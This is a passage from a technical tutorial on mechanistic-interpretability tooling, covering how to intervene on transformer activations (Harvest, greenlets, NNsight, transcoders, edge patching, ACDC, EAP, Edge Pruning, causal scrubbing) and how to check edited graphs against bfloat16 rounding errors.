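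Each name should be unique. By default, Harvest raises an error if the same tag and name appear twice, as they would if all layers ran the same line. The user can instead choose the mode `append`, which collects the values into an array, or `clobber`, which keeps only the last. (Collecting every layer can use a lot of memory.)

A planted value replaces the whole tensor, so a researcher can't directly zero an MLP's output at one token and leave the others alone. Masked injection solves this with two more tagged values, an array of new numbers and a mask that selects where to use them:

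```python
def site(value, name):
    new = sow(jnp.zeros_like(value), tag="edits", name=name + "_new")
    mask = sow(jnp.zeros(value.shape, bool), tag="edits", name=name + "_mask")
    return jnp.where(mask, new, value)
```

The mask is false everywhere by default, so the model runs normally. If we send the relu output (3, 0) through `site` and plant a mask of (False, True) and new values of (0, 1), Harvest replaces only the second entry, and the result is (3, 1).

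TensorFlow warns that Harvest has undefined semantics under automatic differentiation and that its current version ignores gradients in the backward pass at tagged values. It is safer to plant first, which gives an ordinary function, and then differentiate that function.

Harvest's main limitation is that the user has to supply the planted values before the run starts. TensorFlow's *A Tour of Oryx* illustrates this with a function that adds 1 to its input, tags the result and squares it. Planting 5 in place of the tagged value gives 25, whatever the input was.

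### Why every layer needs its own pass

If we edit with fixed values, we need a separate pass for each layer when later edits depend on earlier ones. For example, suppose we run two copies of the block in a row and want to double the output of both MLPs.

With a function at each MLP, this takes one pass. The first MLP gives (1.5, 3), which we double to (3, 6), so the first block returns (4, 8). The second MLP takes that as input and gives (6, 12), which we double to (12, 24), so the final output is (16, 32).

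With planted values, it is tempting to collect both MLP outputs from a normal run, double them and plant them together. The normal run gives (1.5, 3) and (3.75, 7.5), so this would return (1, 2) + (3, 6) + (7.5, 15) = (11.5, 23). This is wrong because the second value comes from a run in which nobody had edited the first MLP. The correct procedure takes three passes:

1. Run the model normally and collect the first MLP's output, (1.5, 3).
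2. Plant (3, 6) there and collect the second MLP's output, (6, 12).
3. Plant both (3, 6) and (12, 24), and read the final output, (16, 32).

If the user's function could run only between passes, replacing every MLP in a 48-layer model with a learned approximation would need 48 passes to find the values and one more to produce the final output. This experiment therefore needs a method that can run the function during the pass.

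### Callbacks at each site

The usual method is to call a user's function at every place in the model that might need an edit:

```python
def forward(self, x, layer, callback):
    hidden = torch.relu(self.w1 @ x)
    hidden = callback(layer, "hidden", hidden)
    out = callback(layer, "mlp_out", self.w2 @ hidden)
    return x + out
```

The callback receives the layer number, the name of the site and the current value, and whatever it returns goes to the next operation. To double every MLP output, the callback returns `2 * value` when the name is `mlp_out` and `value` otherwise. TransformerLens works this way, as do the interception features of the JAX libraries Haiku and Flax.

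Callbacks can express any edit, but they are awkward when an edit depends on more than one value. The GELU replacement in the previous section needed two callbacks and a shared dictionary. An experiment with ten such edits is hard to read because the code no longer appears in the order it runs.

### Pausing the forward pass

A loop would be easier to read. The model would run until it reached a site, pause while the user changed the value, and continue. Python's generators can pause like this, but every function between the model's outermost call and the site would have to become a generator, which would mean rewriting most of the model.

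The greenlet library can pause a whole stack of ordinary function calls at once. The site passes control back to the code that started the model:

```python
from greenlet import greenlet, getcurrent

def site(layer, name, value):
    return getcurrent().parent.switch((layer, name, value))

run = greenlet(model_forward)
event = run.switch(x)
while not run.dead:
    layer, name, value = event
    if name == "mlp_out":
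        value = 2 * value
    event = run.switch(value)
output = event
```

1. The first `switch` starts the forward pass.
2. At each site, the model pauses and the loop receives the layer, name and value.
3. The loop edits the value if it wants to and sends it back, and the model resumes from the same place.
4. When the model finishes, `event` contains its output.

For two copies of our block, this returns (16, 32) in one pass. Variables in the loop keep their values between sites, so the loop doesn't need a separate dictionary.

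Google DeepMind's Mishax library includes a module for this purpose, `safe_greenlet`, which hides the `switch` calls behind an ordinary Python loop. It also prevents two paused forward passes from running in alternation. Such alternation can cause obscure errors in Haiku and Flax because they store some of their state globally. Mishax's source patcher, introduced earlier, can insert the calls to `site`.

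All the code runs in one thread, so JAX can compile a function that uses greenlets. During compilation, the values in the loop are tracers, the stand-ins that JAX uses to record operations. If the loop saves a tracer to an outside list, using it later raises an error, so the compiled function has to return any values the researcher wants to keep. Values also can't cross the boundary of a transformation such as `jax.grad`, but a researcher can calculate gradients by putting the entire loop inside the function that JAX differentiates. If the model runs its layers with `jax.lax.scan`, the layer number is a tracer too, so `if layer == 5` fails, but `jax.lax.switch` can choose the right edit instead.

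### NNsight's intervention graph

NNsight was originally closer to torch.fx. It recorded the operations inside its `with` block in a second graph, the intervention graph, instead of running them immediately. It joined this graph to the model's own.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues formally define the two connections, getters and setters, as edges between two graphs. The model's computation graph has variable nodes V, which hold values, and apply nodes A, which are operations corresponding to PyTorch modules. The user's edit is another such graph, with nodes V′ and A′. Getters are edges from V to A′ that carry model values into the user's code, and setters are edges from V′ to A that carry the results back. In the edit that doubles an MLP's output, the getter carries (1.5, 3) to a multiplication by 2, and the setter carries (3, 6) to the residual addition.

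The combined graph can't have a cycle, so an edit in layer 5 can use a value from layer 3 but not from layer 8, which depends on the edit's result.

In this design, an experiment took four steps:

1. NNsight recorded the user's code, optionally using fake tensors to check shapes and number types.
2. At the end of the block, it had a complete intervention graph.
3. It ran the model and executed each of the user's operations as soon as its inputs were ready.
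4. It kept the values that the user had marked with `.save()`.

A graph like this can be stored as JSON and sent to a server that hosts the model. But activations had no values while NNsight was recording, so ordinary Python code couldn't branch on them.

Later versions of NNsight run the user's code directly. According to the package page for version 0.6.2, NNsight extracts the source code of the `with` block and runs it in a worker thread. When the code accesses a module's `.output`, the thread waits until a PyTorch hook supplies the real tensor, so an `if` statement that checks an activation works normally. The model and the user's code alternate, much as they do in the greenlet loop.

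Here is how to replace every MLP in GPT-2 in a single pass:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    for layer in model.transformer.h:
        layer.mlp.output = f(layer.mlp.input)
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Code must now access layers in the order the model runs them. If it reads layer 5 before layer 2, NNsight raises an `OutOfOrderError` because the model has already passed layer 2. During text generation, code placed after an unbounded loop over the steps never runs, because the loop keeps waiting for another step.

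In-place edits are also a problem again with real tensors. `mlp.output[:] = 0` overwrites the tensor, so a variable that pointed to the old output now contains zeros. To compare the values before and after the edit, a researcher has to clone the output first. For repeated use, `model.edit()` creates a version of the model with the edit built in and leaves the original unchanged.

### Simple replacements

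The simplest replacement is a constant, such as zero or an average. A slightly less drastic edit changes only part of the output, as in the "Paris" demonstration in *graphpatch*.

A low-rank replacement keeps only the most important directions of a weight matrix. In our block, the best rank-1 approximation of W2 is about [[0.28, 0.25], [1.06, 0.93]]. It turns the relu output (3, 0) into roughly (0.8, 3.2) instead of (1.5, 3), so the block returns about (1.8, 5.2) instead of (2.5, 5). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 version has about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the model behaves the same with this version, the task depends on only a small part of what the matrix can do. But the usual method chooses the approximation closest to the matrix itself, which may be inaccurate on the activations the model produces.

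### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers can also train a small network to stand in for a component. A sparse autoencoder reads an activation, represents it with a few active features, and reconstructs the same activation. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, it computes

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where h is the input, z contains the features, h̃′ is the reconstruction, and f is an activation function such as relu that keeps features from going negative. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features.

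A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP completely. With an autoencoder placed after the MLP, the MLP still has to run because the autoencoder only edits its output.

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which also connect layers to one another. Features in layer l read the residual stream there and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement for the MLP in layer l is

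ŷ_l = D_(1→l)·a_1 + D_(2→l)·a_2 + … + D_(l→l)·a_l

where a_k contains the features of layer k and D_(k→l) is the matrix that converts them into a contribution to layer l. A function that sees only the current MLP's input can't compute this sum. The code has to store the features of each layer as the pass goes on, which is simple with a loop or a shared list but impossible with a separate function for each layer.

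Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model. The largest version's next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out obvious continuations. Agreement is therefore probably higher on ordinary text, since much of it is easy to predict. Still, a model that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is not a reliable substitute for the original.

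One cause of the disagreement is that errors accumulate. The transcoder was trained on activations from the original model, but when it replaces every MLP, later layers receive activations that earlier approximations have already changed.

The error terms in an attribution graph are the differences between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output at each layer and token of one prompt. Adding them to the transcoder's outputs, while holding attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed, produces a corrected model with exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

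Suppose a transcoder for our block returns (1.2, 3.1) for x = (1, 2), where the MLP returns (1.5, 3). The error term is (0.3, −0.1), and adding it restores the MLP's output. On x' = (2, 1), the MLP returns (1.5, 4). If the transcoder returns (1.4, 3.5), adding the old error term gives (1.7, 3.4), which is further from the MLP's output than (1.4, 3.5) was. The error term is a constant computed for one prompt, so it can't correct the transcoder in general.

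The exact match also isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because error terms would produce a match even if the transcoder always returned zero. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere, so they rely on perturbation experiments.

**circuit-tracer.** This open-source library loads a model and its transcoders together as a `ReplacementModel`, built on either TransformerLens or NNsight. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues edit features with a list of layers, token positions, feature numbers and new values:

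```python
interventions = [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)]
logits, activations = model.feature_intervention(prompt, interventions)
```

This sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The most likely next word was "Austin", with a probability of 0.44. They then multiplied the features for Texas by −4 and set the features for California to ten times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. "Sacramento" became the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09.

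This is good evidence that the features influence which state the model uses. But the edits are much larger than normal activations, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how strongly the features affect an ordinary run. circuit-tracer also does not replace attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that offers circuit-tracer through a graphical interface, has since announced circuit tracing with attention.

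### Hand-written algorithms as hypotheses

A researcher who thinks they know what a component does can write the algorithm themselves and put it into the model. The difficulty is that the algorithm works with symbols, such as words or true-or-false values, and the model works with vectors. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, handle this with two translation functions:

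```python
def replacement(activation):
    symbols = alpha(activation)      # vectors to symbols
    result = hypothesis(symbols)
    return gamma(result)             # symbols to vectors
```

They divide the model and the algorithm into the same number of steps and require four things, which they call axioms:

- **Component equivalence:** given the model's own previous activation, translated into symbols, each step of the algorithm gives the same result as the model.
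- **Prefix equivalence:** the algorithm still agrees with the model at each step when it runs from the beginning on its own results.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing one step of the model with the algorithm doesn't change the final answer.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the steps up to some point doesn't change the final answer.

Perfect agreement is unrealistic, so the researchers count how often each test fails on a set of inputs. Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 50 steps differs from the model on 2% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on every input.

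Palumbo and colleagues apply the tests to a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT. The model reads a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" and decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it. It was correct on 99.76% of test formulas, which had ten clauses and up to five variables.

They hypothesize that the first layer reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer's MLP check the formula against different assignments of true and false. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They wrote two versions of the neurons' behaviour. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on its list. The other version uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent assignments that make the neuron less active.

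Each failure rate in the table is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The component and prefix tests gave the same results for these steps.

| Test | Reading the clauses | Neurons, simple version | Neurons, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm and the model disagree at this step | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacement changes the final answer | 4.2% | 0.29% | 1.3% |

The simple version predicts the neurons less accurately but preserves the final answer better, so a researcher who checked only the output would choose the less accurate description of the model's internals.

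The results also depend on the translation functions. Palumbo and colleagues count any activation above 0.5 as true, but convert "true" back into an activation of 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas with the simple version and 24.9% with the decision trees. The low failure rates in the table were measured with amplification, so they are weaker evidence for the algorithm alone.

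The definition of agreement matters just as much. For the clauses, "A or B" and "B or A" count as equal. If the order has to match, the failure rate rises from almost zero to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is easy to justify because it makes no difference to the formula and little to the second layer.

Palumbo and colleagues face a harder version of this choice in a model that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues had earlier concluded that this model represents the numbers as sines and cosines and adds them with trigonometric identities. This algorithm passed every test when Palumbo and colleagues counted two intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place and compared them directly, the algorithm's second step disagreed with the model on every input.

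## Rewriting the graph to intervene on single heads and connections

A user function can replace only a node in the captured graph, and the graph contains only the values that the model's code computes. GPT-2's code doesn't separately compute each attention head's contribution to the residual stream, because one matrix multiplication combines all 12 heads of a layer. The code also has no separate value for what one layer passes to another, because every layer reads the same running sum.

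When the graph doesn't produce the value they want to edit, researchers rewrite it. They replace some of its operations with others that return the same result on every input but also produce that value. Most of these rewrites are ordinary algebra, and they usually make the model slower.

### A node for each head

At each token position, head h produces a short vector z_h. The code joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by the layer's output matrix, W_O. Each head's numbers only ever meet their own columns of W_O, so we can cut the matrix into one slice per head:

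W_O = [O_1 | O_2 | … | O_H]

W_O·(z_1, z_2, …, z_H) = O_1·z_1 + O_2·z_2 + … + O_H·z_H

Each term on the right is the vector that one head adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 1, and W_O = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]. The original multiplication gives (4, 5). With the slices, the first head adds 2·(1, 3) = (2, 6) and the second adds 1·(2, −1) = (2, −1), which also makes (4, 5). In PyTorch, the two versions look like this:

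```python
def merged(z, w_o):                      # z has shape [heads, d_head]
    return w_o @ z.flatten()

def split(z, w_o):
    heads, d_head = z.shape
    slices = w_o.reshape(-1, heads, d_head)
    per_head = torch.einsum("dhk,hk->hd", slices, z)
    return per_head.sum(0)
```

The new node, `per_head`, has one row for each head. If the layer has an output bias, the code should add it once, after summing the rows, because it doesn't belong to any head.

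This rewrite is necessary when a researcher wants a head's contribution to reach some later layers but not others. Ablating the head everywhere doesn't require it, because setting z_1 to zero before the original multiplication gives (2, −1), just as deleting the first row of `per_head` does.

We can slice the query, key and value matrices in the same way, which gives each head three inputs of its own. In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values, so we have to give each head its own copy before we can patch the keys for only one of them.

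### The residual stream as a sum

For x = (1, 2), two copies of our block in a row return the sum of the input and both MLP outputs:

(6.25, 12.5) = (1, 2) + (1.5, 3) + (3.75, 7.5)

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this for any layer as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1))

where y_0 is the token embeddings and f_i is the function of layer i. Their modified transformer keeps a list of all earlier outputs instead of a running sum, and each component adds up the list for itself. Every component then has its own edge from every earlier one, and a researcher can edit any of them. (Adding the terms in a different order can change the last few digits of the result.)

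Normalisation complicates this, because each component normalises the stream before using it. Researchers can fold part of the normalisation into the next matrix, as `HookedTransformer` does with the gain. For RMSNorm with gain g and root mean square r, followed by a matrix W,

W·(g ⊙ x / r) = (W·diag(g))·x / r

where diag(g) is a matrix with g on its diagonal. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and adds a learned bias b. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so it folds into W as well, and the bias turns into the constant W·b.

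Only the division by r is left. Because r depends on the whole stream, the terms of the sum still affect one another. Suppose the second block normalises its MLP's input, (2.5, 5). Then r is about 3.95, and the MLP receives (0.63, 1.26), of which (0.25, 0.51) comes from the model's input and (0.38, 0.76) from the first MLP. If we remove the first MLP's term and recompute r, the second MLP receives (1, 2) / 1.58, which is still (0.63, 1.26). The edit has no effect because the two terms point in the same direction. If we instead hold r fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs, the input drops to (0.25, 0.51). Neither answer is wrong, but a researcher should know which one the tool computes.

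### Changing a value for one consumer

Here is a smaller example with two components, A and B:

A = 2x

B = 3(x + A)

output = x + A + B

For x = 1, A is 2, B is 9 and the output is 12. Model code would normally compute x + A once and use it twice:

```python
def captured(x):
    a = 2 * x
    s = x + a
    b = 3 * s
    return s + b
```

In this graph, no edge carries A alone to B or to the output. This version gives each consumer its own copy of A:

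```python
def rewritten(x, to_b=lambda a: a, to_out=lambda a: a):
    a = 2 * x
    b = 3 * (x + to_b(a))
    return x + to_out(a) + b

zero = lambda a: 0 * a
rewritten(1)                            # 12
rewritten(1, to_b=zero, to_out=zero)    # 4
rewritten(1, to_b=zero)                 # 6
rewritten(1, to_out=zero)               # 10
```

Setting A to zero everywhere lowers the output by 8, of which 6 comes through B and 2 comes directly from A. The two effects add up exactly only because every operation here is linear. The drop of 6 also comes from a state that the original program can never be in, where B receives 0 for A while the output receives 2.

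*How To Do Patching Fast*, a blog post that presents the AutoCircuit library, calls this kind of edit "edge patching" and uses "path patching" for edits to an entire route from input to output. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, uses "path patching" for edits to a single edge.

With ordinary hooks, the obvious way to patch the edge from A to B takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
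2. Set A to 0, run the model again and record B's input, which is now 1.
3. Run it a third time with A left alone and B's input set to 1. The output is 6.

Every experiment can reuse the first run, but the other runs differ for each edge. If other components lie between A and B, the second run must also hold them at their normal values, or it will include A's indirect effects.

AutoCircuit skips the second run by calculating B's new input. The input is a sum, so replacing one source changes it by exactly the change in that source:

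new input to v = old input to v + Σ_u m_(u→v)·(ỹ_u − y_u)

Here y_u is the current output of source u, ỹ_u is the value to patch in, and m_(u→v) is 1 for edges to patch and 0 for the rest. For the edge from A to B, this gives 3 + 1·(0 − 2) = 1.

AutoCircuit stores the patch values for all sources in one tensor and the current outputs in another, and keeps a mask for each destination. After one pass to collect the patch values, this lets it patch any set of edges in a single pass. The formula stays correct when another patch has already changed u, because y_u is the current value and not a saved one.

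The formula works only if the stream is a plain sum, as it is in GPT-2 and Llama, where each component normalises its own copy of the stream. It doesn't work for models such as BERT, which normalise the stream itself after every addition.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) timed AutoCircuit against the official, hook-based code on a search that patches every edge of a 2-layer model with 0.5 million parameters, using one GPU. AutoCircuit was significantly faster, and its time didn't depend on how many edges the search kept, while the official code's time varied greatly. AutoCircuit also reuses the results of early layers when it patches later ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. According to the blog post, the ratio should be similar on larger models, but the official code was too slow to test the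 full range on GPT-2.

AutoCircuit builds its graph from a list of sources and destinations rather than capturing it from the model's code. According to the source code in its *Graph utils*, it draws an edge from each source to every destination in a later layer. It supports only a few model classes, including TransformerLens' `HookedTransformer`, and raises an error for any other.

### How the number of connections grows

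In a model with n attention heads, each head has three inputs, and on average about half of the other heads come before it. That makes roughly 1.5·n² connections between heads, which are most of the connections in the model.

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so this estimate gives 31,104 connections. Adding the embeddings, MLPs and final output brings the total to 32,491, close to the 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues report. CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code, has 1,600 heads, which gives an estimate of 3.84 million. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3,872,820. CodeLlama-13B therefore has 11 times as many heads as GPT-2 Small but about 120 times as many connections. Giving each token position its own connections also multiplies the count by the length of the prompt.

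### Pruning connections with ACDC

A circuit is a subgraph that is enough to produce some behaviour. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, finds one by removing edges from the full graph. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching each edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, which is similar to the original but doesn't have the same correct answer. If the patch makes the model's predictions worse by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search.

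Conmy and colleagues measure the damage with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For our example with A and B, we can use the distance from the original output of 12. If the corrupted input is x' = 0, every corrupted value is 0. With τ = 2.5, the search goes like this:

| Edge | Output if patched | Increase in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 3 | 9 | Keep |
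| A → output | 10 | 2 | Remove |
| x → output | 9 | 1 | Remove |
| A → B | 3 | 6 | Keep |
| x → B | 6 | 3 | Keep |
| x → A | 3 | 6 | Keep |

The circuit has four of the six edges and returns 9, which differs from the original output by 3, although no single removal increased the difference by more than 2. τ only limits the increase at each step, so the total can become large when ACDC removes thousands of edges. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tries the edges, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

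ACDC's main problem is speed. It needs a forward pass for each edge, so CodeLlama-13B would require almost 4 million passes over the dataset.

### Faster ways to find a circuit

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the metric with respect to that value:

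estimated effect = (ẽ − e)·∂L/∂e

where e is the value on the original prompt, ẽ is the value on the corrupted one and L is the metric. For the edge from A to B, this gives (0 − 2)·3 = −6, which is correct because the example is linear.

The estimate is less accurate when the model isn't linear. Suppose B is 3·relu(x + A − 2). Then B is 3 on the original input and 0 if it receives A = 0, so the true effect is −3. The gradient at the original input is still 3, so EAP again gives −6. In a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were on average about twice the true effects and weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27).

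On two of three tasks, EAP nevertheless did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that EAP only has to rank the edges correctly to do this. But as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, agreement with a circuit found by hand is a poor standard if that circuit is incomplete.

Bhaskar and colleagues compare how well the circuits reproduce the model's predictions, and EAP does much worse on this test. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1 that mixes the original and corrupted values. It trains all the masks together by gradient descent and then rounds them. The table shows their results on GPT-2 Small with one H100 GPU. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and all the circuits leave out about 96.6% of the edges. Lower KL divergence is better.

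| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 400 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names in the sentence gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time barely changes because the number of training steps is fixed. It uses a lot of memory because the model has to store every earlier output separately. The run on CodeLlama-13B used 32 H100s and found a circuit for evaluating logical expressions from an instruction. The circuit had 1,041 edges and was correct 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model.

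Newer toolkits mostly offer several of these methods together. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, present a library with 13 discovery algorithms, including ACDC and EAP. They have tested six of them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the other seven only on GPT-2. This code finds a circuit with the default algorithm:

```python
from circuitkit import Pipeline

pipe = Pipeline("gpt2", task="ioi")
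pipe.discover(algorithm="eap-ig", level="node")
```

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs, instead of taking it only at the original input. In the relu example, B's input, x + A, goes from 1 to 3, and the gradient is 0 over the first half of that range and 3 over the second. The average is 1.5, so the estimate is −2 · 1.5 = −3, which is the true effect. EAP-IG takes more backward passes than EAP, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges.

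CircuitKIT can also score single neurons. By default, an MLP "neuron" is one entry of the vector that the MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream. To score the hidden units inside the MLP, which is what most researchers mean by neurons, users have to set `mlp_hook` to `post_act`. EAP and EAP-IG need the original and corrupted prompts to have the same number of tokens because they subtract activations position by position. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs with different token counts.

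CircuitKIT runs on version 2 of TransformerLens, whose re-implemented models already have hook points for each head's output. Like AutoCircuit, it doesn't trace the model's code.

### Causal scrubbing and rewriting by hypothesis

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests claims about what each node computes as well as which edges matter. For example, if a node only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with the one from any other even number should not change the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as the most general of the patching methods in their survey.

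Before making the swaps, the researcher can rewrite the model in any way that gives the same result for every input. This allows much more than splitting heads. For any function f, for example, we can write

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

and then claim that f explains what the MLP does and the remainder doesn't matter. Like a transcoder's error term, the remainder makes the equation true however bad f is, so the evidence has to come from replacing the remainder with its value on another input.

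With the imperfect transcoder from the previous section as f, the remainder is (0.3, −0.1) for x = (1, 2) and (0.1, 0.5) for x' = (2, 1). If we swap the second remainder into the run on x, the MLP returns (1.3, 3.6) and the block returns (2.3, 5.6) instead of (2.5, 5). This difference is acceptable if it has little effect on the behaviour under study.

The same approach works for a single direction in an activation vector, with the component along that direction as one node and the rest of the vector as another. A rewrite can also use a product instead of a sum. For example, a researcher can separately scrub the two factors of the gated product in Llama's MLPs.

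Causal scrubbing also treats every path through the model as separate. Our example with A and B has four paths from x to the output:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| x → output | 1 |
| x → A → output | 2 |
| x → B → output | 3 |
| x → A → B → output | 6 |

The contributions add up to 12. To edit one path without affecting the others, the rewritten model needs a separate copy of B for each path through B. This quickly becomes impractical because each additional component doubles the number of paths. Even if we treat each attention layer and MLP of GPT-2 Small as a single node, there are 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million.

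Edge patching can often replace rewriting the graph. *How To Do Patching Fast* shows that the two give the same result if the hypothesis is only a set of important edges and the test uses one original and one corrupted prompt. Edge patching isn't enough if a component needs two different inputs at once. For example, testing whether an MLP passes information from head 0 to head 2 and, separately, from head 1 to head 3 requires two copies of the MLP, one for each route.

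Redwood wrote its own library, rust_circuit, for this work. It represents a model as a graph of tensor operations and provides matchers for finding nodes and functions for rewriting them. With a library like this, a researcher can split a layer into heads by editing the graph, whereas TransformerLens has the split built into its model code.

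## Checking that the edited graph measures what was intended

A graph with a wrong edit usually still runs and returns plausible logits. A researcher who expected a small effect may well see one and not notice the mistake. Running four short tests in order before the real experiment catches most mistakes.

### Four tests before the experiment

The first test, before making any edit, is to run the captured graph and the original model on the same prompts and compare their logits. One prompt isn't enough. Suppose we record a graph from a run on (1, 2), using the version of our block that skips its MLP unless the sum of x is positive. The graph also agrees with the original on (2, 1). But on (−1, −2) the original skips the MLP and returns (−1, −2), while the recorded graph runs it and returns (−1, −1).

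The test prompts should include anything that might make the code take a different path, such as padding or a prompt much longer than the capture example. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who write model adapters, recommends starting with a single token, which is enough to reveal most adapter bugs, then trying 5 to 10, then more.

Next, replace a component with a copy of itself:

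```python
gm = symbolic_trace(Block())
x = torch.tensor([1., 2.])
before = gm(x)
matches = subgraph_rewriter.replace_pattern(gm, mlp, mlp)
assert len(matches) == 1
torch.testing.assert_close(gm(x), before)   # still (2.5, 5)
```

If replacing a part of the graph with an equivalent function changes the output, the replacement has a wrong shape, a missing bias or a bad connection. This test would also have caught the earlier pair of hooks that dropped the gate from Llama's MLP, because those hooks change the logits even when the user's function is the model's own activation function.

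An edit that never runs or that matches the wrong place also passes this test. Counting the matches helps catch both errors. GPT-2 Small should have 12 GELUs and 25 normalisations (two per layer and one at the end). Checking the number of matches in each layer is better still. In a graph from torch.export, this can be done with `node.meta["nn_module_stack"]`, which lists the modules that each node came from.

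Finally, we can test an edit whose effect we can work out in advance. If we zero both the attention output and the MLP output of layer 5, the residual stream leaving the layer must equal the stream entering it. Activations in layers 0 to 4 must not change, since they don't depend on layer 5. In a language model, an edit at the seventh token also can't affect the first six.

### Telling rounding from a bug

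These comparisons need a tolerance unless the edit only adds zeros. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in large models, stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, so the values it can represent just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows that the order of addition can change a result in bfloat16, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then leaves it at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

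Many graph edits reorder sums, including the split of an attention layer into heads. GPU routines also reorder sums in an unedited graph, because they choose how to divide a sum according to the size of the input, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. A prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on what else is in its batch. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that the first matrix of a batched product may differ from the same product computed alone. In practice the effect on a prompt's activations is small, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found them largely unaffected by batch size. Using the same batch for both models is still an easy precaution.

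Comparing generated text is a poor check, because one rounding difference can change a token and then everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from a mathematics competition, using 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size and always taking the most likely token. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

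The TransformerLens guide gives these limits for the largest difference between an adapter and the Hugging Face model:

| Number format | Attention code | Normal difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Separate operations | Below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit | PyTorch's combined attention function | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 | Separate operations | Below 0.01 |

These limits suit two models that run almost the same code. A graph that adds numbers in a different order can exceed the last limit without having a bug. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so two unequal logits near 20 differ by at least 0.125.

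A small bug can also stay within the limits. RMSNorm adds a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. If a copy uses 0.00001 where the original uses 0.000001, the second entry of the result for the vector (1, 2) changes by about 0.000002, which looks like 32-bit rounding.

Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether a difference comes from rounding or from the wrong constant. Rounding differences shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while the wrong constant still changes the result by 0.000002. Rounding differences may shrink less in models that convert values to 32 bits internally, as Hugging Face's Llama does in its normalisation layers. A 64-bit copy takes four times the memory of a 16-bit one, so for a large model it makes sense to test one layer or a smaller model with the same code.

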